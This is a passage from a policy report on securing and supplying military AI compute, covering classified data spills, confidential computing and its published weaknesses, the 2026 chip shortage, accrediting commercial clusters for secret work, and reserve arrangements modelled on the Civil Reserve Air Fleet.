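Harmless items can also become sensitive when combined. A fuel order for one port reveals little, but orders for fuel, blood and spare parts at the same few ports in the same week could reveal where a force is gathering. Officials can therefore classify a collection even when each item is unclassified. AI makes this problem worse, because models are good at finding such patterns and because having a big cluster encourages users to put all their data in one place.

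People can also mistakenly put classified data on a system that isn't approved for it, for instance by pasting a paragraph from a secret report into a prompt. This is called a spill. Security staff have to isolate the affected machines, find every copy, and erase or destroy the drives that hold them. On a commercial cluster, the copies may be in logs, backups and temporary files on many servers, some of them shared with other customers.

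A spill of classified information into training data is harder to clean up. Nobody can reliably remove one fact from a trained model, so the engineers would have to treat the whole model as classified or go back to a version they saved before the spill. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, going back five days loses 50,000 GPU-days of work.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer has to decrypt data before working on it, and an administrator could read it at that point. Cloud companies sell a technology called confidential computing, which is designed to prevent this in hardware. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory and encrypts it with keys that the cloud operator never holds. It then issues a signed report on what software is running, a step called attestation, and the customer sends the data only after verifying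 the report. On Nvidia's B200, the hardware also encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs.

Measurements of how much confidential computing slows a GPU vary a lot. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that an H100 running language models lost 4 to 8% of its output. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that a rented H100 lost about 15% with a small model and 17.5% with a bigger one. (Their paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the loss by the slower speed.) They suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

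In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) reduced the performance loss during inference to between 1 and 3% on the newer B200. The loss was 35 to 39% on a single GPU with one standard software package, so most of it depended on the software. It arises partly because confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to every instruction the processor sends to the GPU. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions together cut the slowdown to 4%. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in a low figure, but they explain where the time goes in enough detail for others to check.

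Confidential computing slows training more than it slows running a model, because the GPUs exchange far more data during training. On eight GPUs, training took 11 to 13% longer, or 24% longer in an 8-bit format. All those tests took place inside one server. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different servers, so the data has to take a slower path through the processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time that adds. Confidential computing is therefore practical for running a model that fits in one server, but the slowdown for a training run across thousands of GPUs is unknown and could be large.

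The protection also has weaknesses. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's memory encryption always scrambles the same data in the same location the same way, so they could match the patterns and work out the key that signs the attestation reports. With that key, they could pass Nvidia's check while running the work unprotected. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

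The attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. But a hostile intelligence service could recruit a data center technician. If customers still have to trust the operator's staff, confidential computing loses much of its appeal for military secrets.

Some attacks don't need physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a software-only attack called Fabricked in April 2026, which let a malicious cloud operator read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge the attestation reports. AMD's *TDXRay* describes another technique, which tracks which parts of memory a protected Intel machine is using. The pattern may hint at what the machine is doing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out that Nvidia's part of the system is proprietary and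 so complex that researchers find it hard to inspect. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how many more flaws there are.

US rules don't appear to accept confidential computing as a substitute for a classified site. Under a Pentagon requirement listed by STIG Viewer (2025), data up to the secret level must stay on dedicated cloud infrastructure in facilities approved for classified information. A shared server in an ordinary building meets neither condition, even if its memory is encrypted. A government at war could relax the rule, but the attacks described above are a good reason not to. Confidential computing is more useful as extra protection for unclassified work, for example to keep a curious employee or a hacker away from a military model's weights.

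### Training on the secrets themselves

Models on classified networks have so far used secret documents without being trained on them. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. The model's weights don't change, and the program can limit each analyst to the documents their job allows, as The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* explains.

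In March 2026 a US defence official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centers, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

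The plan suggests that officials expect training on open data to fall short for some jobs. Training on commercial photographs may not cover the output of a secret radar satellite, and training on public text won't cover the code words in an enemy's radio traffic. Retrieval can supply a few examples with each question, but that is a poor substitute for training on thousands. The size of the gap is unclear, so the test with unclassified material is a sensible start. If a model trained only on commercial pictures does nearly as well as analysts need, training on secret ones may not be worth the trouble.

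Once a model has been trained on secret data, no program can reliably withhold those secrets from some users and not others, so a person cleared for one operation might get answers that draw on another. The weights would also be classified, so engineers could not send them back to an open cluster and would have to do any further training on classified chips. That is manageable for a specialised model, but training a leading model from scratch on secret data would need a larger classified cluster than any agency is known to have.

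### Deciding where a job may run

1. List everything the job will put on the machines, including the questions, the results, the logs and the model itself.
2. Grade the most sensitive item. Then consider what an enemy could learn from the whole collection, or from a sudden change in how much the military uses the cluster, and raise the grade if necessary.
3. If everything is public or low-risk, use any commercial cluster that the government can get.
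4. If some of it is controlled but unclassified, use a cloud with approval for IL4 or IL5. Confidential computing can add protection but doesn't replace the approval.
5. If any of it is secret, look for parts that can run outside, such as training on open data or testing software with invented records. Copy the results into the classified network and run the rest there.
6. If too few classified chips are free, use a smaller model or postpone the least valuable jobs.

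## Clearing a commercial cluster for classified work

A government that runs out of chips cleared for classified work can try to convert a commercial cluster. American spy agencies ran short in 2026, while companies were opening the largest clusters ever built, but the agencies could not simply move their secret work onto those clusters. The newest chips need unusual buildings, and clearing a cluster requires checks, building work and approvals that take months even when everyone is in a hurry.

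### The shortage of 2026

The agencies were short of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which joins an ordinary processor to two GPUs. Nvidia sells it in racks of 72 GPUs. Each rack draws around 120 kilowatts, perhaps ten times as much as a conventional one. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips. A data center built for older machines may need new transformers, pipes and pumps before it can run even a few of these racks.

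Without these chips, the CIA and the NSA could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Pentagon and the spy agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for buildings that could hold the chips. New models also needed more computing power than many experts had expected a year or two earlier. The agencies run most of their classified models on Amazon's cloud, so they were limited to what Amazon had built for them.

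The $9 billion the White House approved was for power and cooling as well as chips. It also began moving $800 million from other budgets to bring in some capacity sooner. At Colossus 2's cost per chip, that would pay for about 10,000 GPUs. In the meantime, the NSA could keep using Anthropic's Mythos on older chips.

Money could not end the shortage quickly. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, even immediate approval would have left a significant delay while Amazon and other providers built suitable classified data centers. Companies also could not quickly upgrade commercial data centers for classified work. The newspaper relied on unnamed officials and did not say how many months the delay would last, but the Pentagon's published rules make the claim credible. The big commercial sites had enough power and cooling but lacked the guards and cleared staff found at classified sites, where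 power and cooling were too limited.

### What Congress did

The public record shows only part of what Congress did about the request. Intelligence agencies need one law to authorise their programmes and another to fund them. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its authorization bill by 14 votes to 3 on May 21, and the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own on July 20. The House bill would significantly increase funding for access to leading AI models, according to ExecutiveGov. The amounts are secret. The Senate committee put them in a classified annex, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

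Most intelligence money comes through the annual defence spending bill. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft awaiting a committee session. The government has been running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11. Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's spending and rule out new programmes, so most of the $9 billion has probably had to wait, unless Congress made an exception for it. Nothing public shows that Congress has approved the money.

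The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for access to advanced computing, including new high-security AI facilities. A week later, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) ordered a report, also within 90 days, on secret and top secret cloud services for civilian agencies. It also ordered a review of the rules for hosting national security systems in clouds, so some of the requirements below may change.

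### What each Impact Level demands

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, sets out the Pentagon's rules for cloud companies in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The tiers in the table are grades of background investigation, from 1 (the lightest) to 5.

| Level | Data it admits | Machines and building | Network | Company staff |
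|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other low-risk unclassified data | Shared with any customer | Public internet | Any nationality; Tier 1 |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | May be shared, with strong separation in software | Private link to the Pentagon's unclassified network | US citizens, nationals or permanent residents; Tier 2 |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | Physically separate from customers outside the federal government | Private link; must keep working if the Pentagon cuts off the internet | As IL4, but Tier 4 for people with access to customers' data |
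| IL6 | Information up to secret | Dedicated machines in a building approved for secrets | Private links to the Pentagon's secret network | US citizens only; Tier 3 and a secret clearance, or Tier 5 for some jobs |

The biggest change comes between IL5 and IL6. Up to IL5, a company can keep government machines in the same building as everyone else's, and the separation rules cover the machines and the network. At IL6 the rules also cover the building, and the company has to run the whole service, including its management software, inside a closed environment. DISA expects the result to be a close copy of the company's commercial cloud, on separate hardware.

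DISA's guide covers systems only up to the secret level. The Pentagon uses "IL7" for its most highly classified systems, but Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls the term "semi-official". The guide doesn't include requirements for IL7, so a company must follow separate rules.

For the most sensitive intelligence, those rules require a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), which an intelligence agency must inspect and accredit. A SCIF has solid walls from the floor to the true ceiling, alarms, and protection against eavesdropping on sound or electronic signals. Visitors leave their phones outside, and builders must put bars across any duct wide enough for an intruder. A liquid-cooled data center has many pipes, cables and ducts passing through its walls, so it would be much easier to build in these protections from the start. The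 requirements for secret material are less strict. On Pentagon premises, the machines can stand in a secure room approved for "open storage", where secret material need not go back into a safe at night.

### Converting a site, step by step

**Contract and ownership.** A company that wants to run a cloud at IL6 faces a circular requirement. The Pentagon normally can't sign a cloud contract until the service is authorized at the right level. But a company can't get IL6 authorization until its building has a facility clearance, and it can't get the clearance without a contract that requires access to classified information. A company that already does classified work in a cleared building avoids the problem. Otherwise, the Pentagon's chief information officer can grant a waiver that allows the contract to be signed before the service is authorized. A planner could prepare in peacetime by giving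 likely suppliers small classified contracts.

Investigators then check who owns and controls the company. A foreign shareholder or lender with enough influence can hold up a clearance until the company limits that influence. The company's top managers need clearances too. DISA requires six months' notice before a cloud company changes ownership, so military customers have time to move their data out. Unless an official makes an exception, the data must stay in the United States, its territories or Pentagon premises abroad.

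**Rebuilding.** Builders separate the classified area from the rest of the site and control every entrance. For Pentagon equipment inside a commercial data center, the guide allows a room or cage with video cameras, intrusion alarms and electronic locks that record each entry. Classified systems may need more protection. If the site already runs Grace Blackwell chips, most of the power and cooling equipment can stay. Converting an older, air-cooled site would take nearly as much work as building a new one.

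Technicians cut the cluster off from the internet by replacing its ordinary network connections with private ones to the Pentagon's secret network. This is difficult because a commercial cluster relies on outside computers all day. Engineers monitor it from a head office, servers fetch software updates, and some programs check their licences online. The company has to provide a copy of each of these services inside the closed environment. Equipment makers may also monitor the cooling and power controls remotely, so those need attention too.

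**Encryption.** All data on the drives must be encrypted with keys that only the Pentagon controls. Technicians also install approved devices to encrypt traffic leaving the site. The guide requires a separate key for each small portion of the data, so that officials can destroy one key to make that portion unreadable and still keep the rest.

**Cleared staff.** Anyone with access to the classified machines must be an American citizen with at least a secret clearance. Some administrators need the deeper Tier 5 investigation, and at least five people at the company must have passed one. Cleaners and repair workers need a Tier 3 investigation or an escort. These rules could exclude many of the people who know the cluster best, including foreign engineers who work there legally.

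**Authorization to operate.** The approval has two stages. First, an independent assessor tests the cloud service against a long list of requirements, and DISA decides whether to grant a provisional authorization. For a commercial site at IL6, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency clears the building and reviews the test results with DISA. Second, each military customer needs an authorization to operate its own system on that cloud, from an official who formally accepts the remaining risk. FedRAMP, the government-wide programme which the Impact Levels build on, renamed its approval "certification" in 2026 to avoid confusion with the authorization to operate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

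**Moving in data and models.** At full speed, a 100-gigabit-per-second link would transfer a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds and a 10-petabyte archive in a little over nine days. Staff can load unclassified models and public data for testing before the authorization, but they can't load secret files until it is granted.

There is no published duration for a conversion of this size, so the best available guide to some steps is a related project:

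| Step | Guide to the time it takes | What can run in parallel | What a waiver could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and ownership | Six months' notice of a change of owner | Building design | The wait for authorization before a contract |
| Rebuilding | Colossus 2 took eight months from cleared land to 110,000 running chips; a typical new project takes about 24 | Staff checks and security paperwork | Very little |
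| Network separation and encryption | Part of the six months below | The later stages of rebuilding | Some tests, but not the installation |
| Cleared staff | Often several months in recent years, and longer for top secret | Everything before secret files arrive | The wait for full clearance, using interim clearances and escorts |
| Authorization | About six months from delivery to classified work for the Los Alamos machine Mission | Documents and early tests | The final decision, using a conditional authorization |
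| Moving in data | About nine days for 10 petabytes | Unclassified files can go in early | Nothing |

The Los Alamos figure comes from a plan, and a commercial owner without secure buildings and cleared staff could easily take longer. Even approved sites need time to adapt when requirements change. DISA updated its requirements in January 2025 and gave existing IL5 and IL6 clouds until the end of that year to comply.

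Leasing a commercial hall may speed up clearance. Under the guide, commercial space counts as Pentagon premises if the Pentagon leases it and Pentagon staff control it. A private cloud in government facilities doesn't need authorization before the contract is signed, but it does need it before starting work. If a leased hall qualified, the army could post its own guards and have its own officials assess the site, but other military services couldn't rely on the army's approval.

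A conditional authorization lets a system start work while its operators fix known problems. In a war, an official might accept an incomplete set of test results or a missing backup system. An overlooked internet connection would be much riskier, since an enemy who found it might be able to read everything on the cluster. Waivers shorten the paperwork, but builders still have to put up walls and install equipment.

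### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the startup Reflection on its secret and top secret networks. Oracle joined a few hours later. Anthropic was absent because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The announcements did not include start dates or payments. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had permission to operate on the networks yet.

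Newer AI suppliers said the military had cut the time needed to bring them onto secret and top secret systems from 18 months or longer to less than three months, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World, *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*.

Those three months cover admitting a supplier's product to a network, which doesn't require building a data center. Suppose OpenAI puts a model on Amazon's existing secret cloud. Amazon has already had the building and staff cleared, disconnected the cloud from the internet and passed the tests. DISA lets a new service rely on those earlier approvals, so the assessors can concentrate on the model and the software around it. Cutting this process to a day would not by itself give the Pentagon more classified GPUs.

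The spy agencies' chip shortage continued in the month of the announcement despite the new agreements. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, which needed a separate deal.

The faster admissions are still good evidence that paperwork can be sped up. If the suppliers are right, a process that used to take a year and a half took less than three months once the Pentagon urgently wanted alternatives to Anthropic. The suppliers gave no breakdown, so some of the gain may have come from giving their applications priority over others. A wartime planner could reasonably hope for a similar speedup in authorizing a converted cluster, but not in the building work.

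### A timeline for 100,000 GPUs

Consider a commercial site with ten halls of 10,000 GPUs each. The following assumptions are deliberately simple:

- The site is in the United States, has an American owner, and already has modern chips with enough power and liquid cooling.
- The Pentagon wants to use it for data up to secret, and the contract is ready on the first day.
- If the owner has no facility clearance, clearing the company and its staff takes six months.
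- Rebuilding takes two months for one hall, or eight months for the whole site at once. This includes cutting off the internet and installing encryption.
- Testing and authorization take six months for the first hall or for the whole site. A conditional authorization takes two.
- Loading the data takes another two weeks.
- After the first hall opens, the others follow at one a month. Each later hall is out of use for only three and a half months, because the assessors have already approved the design.

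If the owner has no clearance and the Pentagon converts the whole site at once, the rebuilding and staff clearance happen at the same time. Rebuilding takes longer, so the total is 8 + 6 + 0.5 = 14.5 months. If the Pentagon converts one hall at a time, staff clearance takes longer than rebuilding the first hall, so that hall is ready after 6 + 6 + 0.5 = 12.5 months. The last of the ten halls opens nine months after the first.

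| Plan | First secret work | All 100,000 GPUs ready | Computing lost during conversion, in GPU-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, owner not cleared | 14.5 months | 14.5 months | 1,450,000 |
| One hall at a time, owner not cleared | 12.5 months | 21.5 months | 400,000 |
| One hall at a time, owner and staff already cleared | 8.5 months | 17.5 months | 400,000 |
| One hall at a time, already cleared, conditional authorization | 4.5 months | 13.5 months | 360,000 |

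A GPU-month is one GPU running for a month. In the last column, each hall counts as lost from the start of its rebuilding until its secret work begins. A hall could spend some of that time on unclassified military jobs while the assessors finish.

If the owner has no clearance, converting one hall at a time opens the first hall only two months sooner than converting the whole site at once. But it keeps most of the site working for existing customers and loses less than a third as much computing. If clearances are already in place, the first hall opens four months sooner, and a conditional authorization saves another four. Peacetime clearances therefore save as much time as a wartime waiver, with less risk to the secrets.

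The first hall may also be enough for some time. Running chat for two million people would take about 2,300 GPUs on the earlier assumptions, so the hall's 10,000 could serve everyone in the Pentagon with plenty left to process intercepts and target lists. A planner would need a good reason to close the whole site for over a year, such as a plan to train a very large model on secret data.

If the Pentagon had started converting an uncleared company's cluster on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the first hall would not have been ready until March 2027. With a cleared company, it would have been ready in mid-November 2026. Only the plan with a conditional authorization would have provided computing for secret work by summer 2026.

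These totals could easily be too low. If the site had air-cooled chips and needed complete reconstruction, rebuilding the whole site might take as long as a new project, typically 24 months, bringing the total to 30.5 months. Splitting a cluster may also be awkward, because the halls often share a network and a cooling system.

### Why the drives cannot go back

The owner would want the cluster back at the end of the war, and the main difficulty would be removing secret data from the drives. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of its location, and the contents remain until new data overwrites them. Even overwriting may fail on a solid-state drive, which spreads data across many memory cells to make them last and keeps spare cells that ordinary software cannot reach. An old copy of a secret file can therefore survive in cells that the computer no longer lists.

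In principle, if everything on a drive is encrypted, destroying the key makes all of it unreadable at once, even in the spare cells. DISA requires this method for most accidental spills and for customers leaving a cloud. At IL4 and IL5, a company may reuse a drive for other customers once it has thoroughly erased the data.

The rule at IL6 is stricter. A company that runs a Secret-level cloud on Pentagon premises may not reuse its storage at a lower level of classification. When a drive wears out, staff must sanitise it by the NSA's methods, which for solid-state drives generally means grinding them into tiny pieces. The caution makes sense because erasing the encryption key protects the data only if no copy of the key survives and no program ever wrote unencrypted data to the drive. An enemy who bought a used drive could keep it for decades while waiting for a way to read it.

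Replacing the drives would cost little compared with the value of the site. If the site had two drives for each GPU, at $500 each, replacing all 200,000 would cost $100 million, while the site would be worth about $8.1 billion at Colossus 2's cost per chip. But the owner might wait months for that many new drives, and could not send failed ones back to the manufacturer during the war.

The GPUs should be easier to return because their main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. But each server also has small memory chips that keep its basic software when the power is off, and technicians would have to check or replace those chips before reconnecting the server to the internet.

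A planner who expects to return the cluster can limit the damage at the start. Technicians could remove the drives from the GPU servers, set the servers to load their software over the internal network, and keep all classified files in a separate storage room. After the war, the Pentagon would keep or destroy the contents of that room. Some jobs would run more slowly because the servers would have no drives of their own for temporary files.

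## Building or reserving military compute before a war

Much of the delay in converting a commercial cluster comes from work that a government could do in peacetime, such as constructing secure buildings, granting staff security clearances and approving designs. There are four main ways to do this work early. The Pentagon can build and own data centers, cloud companies can build classified ones and rent them out, or private companies can build on military land. Companies can also keep their clusters in commercial use and promise to hand over part of them in a war, as US airlines already do with aircraft.

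| Approach | Cost to the government | Time to readiness | Control in a war | Who replaces old chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned data centers | Tens of billions of dollars up front | About two years after the money arrives | Strongest | The government |
| Classified regions built by cloud companies | Rent | At once if built, about two years if not | The company runs the machines | The company |
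| Private data centers on military land | Use of the land | About two years after the lease | Depends on the lease | The company |
| Standby contracts | A yearly fee, plus rent when used | Days for unclassified work, months for secret work | Agreed in advance | The company |

The two-year figures assume that each project takes as long as a typical American data center.

### The AI Arsenal

The Pentagon plans to own more computing capacity through the AI Arsenal, part of its budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book* (2026) describes several hardened data centers, to be built at the same time, accredited as SCIFs (secure facilities for classified intelligence) and equipped with a first set of GPUs and AI supercomputers. The Pentagon now pays for "scattered clusters" of GPUs and wants to plan them as one system. An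 official said the new machines would support AI across the federal government as well as the military, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*.

A planner with such a system would not have to displace tenants or negotiate with an owner, and the buildings would already meet the strictest standard. At Colossus 2's cost per chip, the $29.5 billion in the justification book would buy about 360,000 GPUs. The real number would be lower because hardened SCIFs cost more than ordinary data halls.

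Sources also give two other cost figures, $46 billion and $4.2 billion. The larger one appears to cover the whole plan. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places the $46 billion inside a $102.5 billion request for new technology, and the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that the Pentagon requested the full $102.5 billion for fiscal 2027. When the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* calls the $46 billion a multi-year investment, "multi-year" must therefore describe how long the money would take to spend, rather than when the Pentagon would request it.

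The defence secretary's office would spend the $29.5 billion on procurement. The $4.2 billion is for a procurement line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The secretary's office lists no line of that name among its own purchases, so it probably belongs to another defence agency. If so, $12.3 billion of the $46 billion remains, presumably for research, construction and running costs. The $4.2 billion might instead be an earlier label for part of the $29.5 billion, in which case adding the two figures would count that money twice.

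### What Congress had funded by December 2026

Congress had approved no money for the AI Arsenal as of December 5, 2026. The Pentagon put the plan in a $350 billion request separate from its regular budget, and that request depended on a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes out of 100 that most bills need. The $4.2 billion line depended on the same bill and had received nothing in the two previous years.

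In July, House Republicans proposed a framework for that bill with only $60 billion for defence, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026). Gökmen (2026), citing Axios, put the defence share at $67 billion. Neither amount would have covered both the AI Arsenal and the $47 billion that the Pentagon wanted from the same bill for munitions. The House adopted the framework by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on one before the November midterms.

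On November 18 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it was an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes for the full package, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the full package was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that he thought a smaller bill would have to address the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran left in the defence budget. Once Democrats take control of both chambers in January, Republicans will be unable to pass a reconciliation bill alone.

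Senators moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion request into the annual defence spending bill, which might still have funded the AI Arsenal, but most of that money is for weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. That leaves about $13 billion, less than half of what the secretary's office wanted for the AI Arsenal. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no money for AI infrastructure.

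The bill has not passed. None of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by November 30, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Thune began work on December 3 on a package that would combine another stopgap with the annual defence policy bill. The White House wants the stopgap to include extra money for programmes including Golden Dome and submarines. Stopgaps do not extend programmes funded through reconciliation, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, so a plain extension would not help the AI Arsenal.

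Even if Congress suddenly approved the money, the computing power would take years to arrive. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of that law's money, according to the same statement. If Congress funded the AI Arsenal this month and construction took the usual 24 months, the first sites would open at the end of 2028, or later if contracts were as slow as they were under the 2025 law. In August, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, pressed senators for more AI spending. Asked about going without the reconciliation money, he said, "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast," according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*.

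In NSPM-11, the White House also ordered a broader roadmap for access to advanced computing. It was due on September 3, 2026, but no public version seems to have appeared. Officials may have kept it secret because it would show where the agencies are short of chips. NSPM-11 also refers to a "strategic reserve" of people rather than machines. That reserve could still be useful, because the government has few engineers of its own who could run a borrowed cluster.

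### Classified regions built by cloud companies

Amazon said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government and start construction in 2026. It plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top secret, secret and unclassified government clouds. That is more than the power available to the computing equipment at Colossus 2, although the classified share could be much smaller.

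Amazon can start building without waiting for Congress, and it already has staff with security clearances and an approved design. It bears the risk that the chips will be out of date before it recovers their cost. The government pays rent and can stop when it no longer needs the machines, unless it has committed to a longer rental.

This doesn't create much of a reserve. Amazon can't rent classified machines to ordinary customers between crises, so it has little reason to build more than agencies are likely to use. During the chip shortage of 2026, agencies needed more than it had built. If the Pentagon wanted spare classified GPUs, it would have to pay for them while they stood idle. Amazon's staff would still run the machines, which is awkward for a government that wants no company to be able to switch off its AI.

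The money to rent computing also tends to come from a budget that war drains. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that the military usually buys recurring services, including most of its command software, with operations and maintenance money. The same accounts pay for training and repairs, and the war with Iran has drained them. By May the Pentagon had put the war's cost at $29 billion, and the navy was cutting exercises and flying hours. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the military, so he has a financial interest in how the problem is fixed, but the problem is real. Unless Congress sets money aside for computing, a war can increase the military's need for it while using up the money to rent it.

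### Private data centers on military land

The Army has land that AI companies need, and it needs the computing power they have. The Army has conditionally selected private developers to build data centers at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, for roughly $2 billion each. The developers would lease the land and give the Army computing power in return. The Army has since invited proposals for more bases, and ClearanceJobs reports that the Pentagon plans data centers on the land of several armed services.

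If the $2 billion includes the chips, it would buy about 25,000 GPUs per site at Colossus 2's cost per GPU. That would be plenty for most of the armed forces' current AI work, but the Army would own none of them. It would have a right only to the share the lease promised, and the developer could rent the rest to anyone the lease allowed. To get more in a war, the Army would need either a clause in the lease or the same kind of priority order it would use on any other cluster.

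Owning the land gives the Army only limited power over a data center built on it. The general law on leasing military land, 10 U.S.C. 2667, lets a service revoke a lease at any time unless its secretary waives that right. Developers will probably ask for the waiver, because a bank is unlikely to lend $2 billion for a building that the Army could close at will. Even if the Army kept the right, revoking the lease would return only the land, and the Army would still not own the GPUs or employ the people who run them.

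A base already has guards, a fence and perhaps a line to a military network, which help, but a data center there would still need clearance to handle secret data. The quicker clearance for halls that the Pentagon leases and staffs itself probably wouldn't apply at Fort Bliss, where the company would be the tenant and would presumably control the building. The Army could solve this by reserving one hall in the lease and having it built to the standard for secret data from the start, which would cost far less than rebuilding it during a war.

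The selections are conditional, so a planner shouldn't count either site as available yet. The House defence spending bill would also require scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026).

### How fast a reserve ages

GPUs lose much of their relative value within a few years, whereas armies can store shells for decades. If the AI Arsenal bought 360,000 chips like those at Colossus 2, they would provide as much compute as about 900,000 H100s, or 4.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world total kept tripling each year, the same chips would make up 1.5% after one year and 0.5% after two.

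The chips would still do the jobs the Pentagon bought them for, but the newest models might run badly on them or not at all, as the spy agencies found with older chips in 2026. If chips and servers accounted for two-thirds of the $29.5 billion and lasted five years, replacing them would cost the Pentagon almost $4 billion a year. The secretary's office plans to spend no more than $440 million in any year from 2028 to 2031 on all the equipment in the same part of its regular budget, so a later Congress would have to provide the rest.

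Buildings last longer than chips, so the government could build secure halls with power and cooling, fill only some of them, and buy the newest chips for the rest when a war looked likely. But it would then be competing with other buyers for chips, perhaps when Taiwan could not ship them. Rack designs also change quickly, and a hall designed for today's racks might not be able to cool those of 2030.

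An idle GPU ages about as fast as a busy one, so government ownership makes most sense for daily work, such as searching intercepts. If the government needs chips only for a sudden increase in demand, it would be cheaper to let someone else use them until then.

### How the Civil Reserve Air Fleet works

The United States has handled aircraft this way since the early 1950s. Airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet promise the Pentagon the use of particular aircraft, with crews, in an emergency. In return, they can compete for the military's peacetime passenger and cargo business. The airlines keep flying their ordinary routes, maintain the aircraft and replace old ones.

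The head of US Transportation Command can call up the fleet in three stages, with the defence secretary's approval. The first stage covers a regional crisis, the second a major war, and the third a national mobilisation. Aircraft must be ready within 24 hours in the first two stages and 48 hours in the third. The airlines' own crews fly the aircraft, the military decides where they go, and the government pays rates agreed beforehand.

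The Pentagon has called up the fleet for three operations. It activated the first stage in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the second in January 1991. It used the first stage again in February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq. In August 2021 it called up 18 airliners to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan. They carried people onward from safer airports, which left military aircraft free for the more dangerous flights in and out of Kabul. The Pentagon has never needed the third stage.

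The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is useful even when the military doesn't activate it, because airlines often supply enough aircraft voluntarily. Both sides already know the price, the pilots know the procedures, and the military has inspected the companies.

### A standby fleet of GPUs

The closest existing parallel is the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve, which the US Space Force has been developing. Under it, satellite companies agree in peacetime to provide extra services during a crisis. Computing has no established equivalent. The Pentagon can order cloud services at every level of classification from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle through a standing contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. This avoids the delay of negotiating a new contract, but it doesn't require the companies to hold any GPUs in reserve.

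A compute reserve could borrow the airlines' three stages:

1. In a regional crisis, companies would hand over machines that they already rent out on interruptible terms. Amazon sells such capacity at a discount and can take it back with two minutes' notice, so the customers have accepted the risk.
2. In a major war, they would also give up an agreed share of the GPUs that run finished models. Chatbots would become slower, or free users would lose access for a while.
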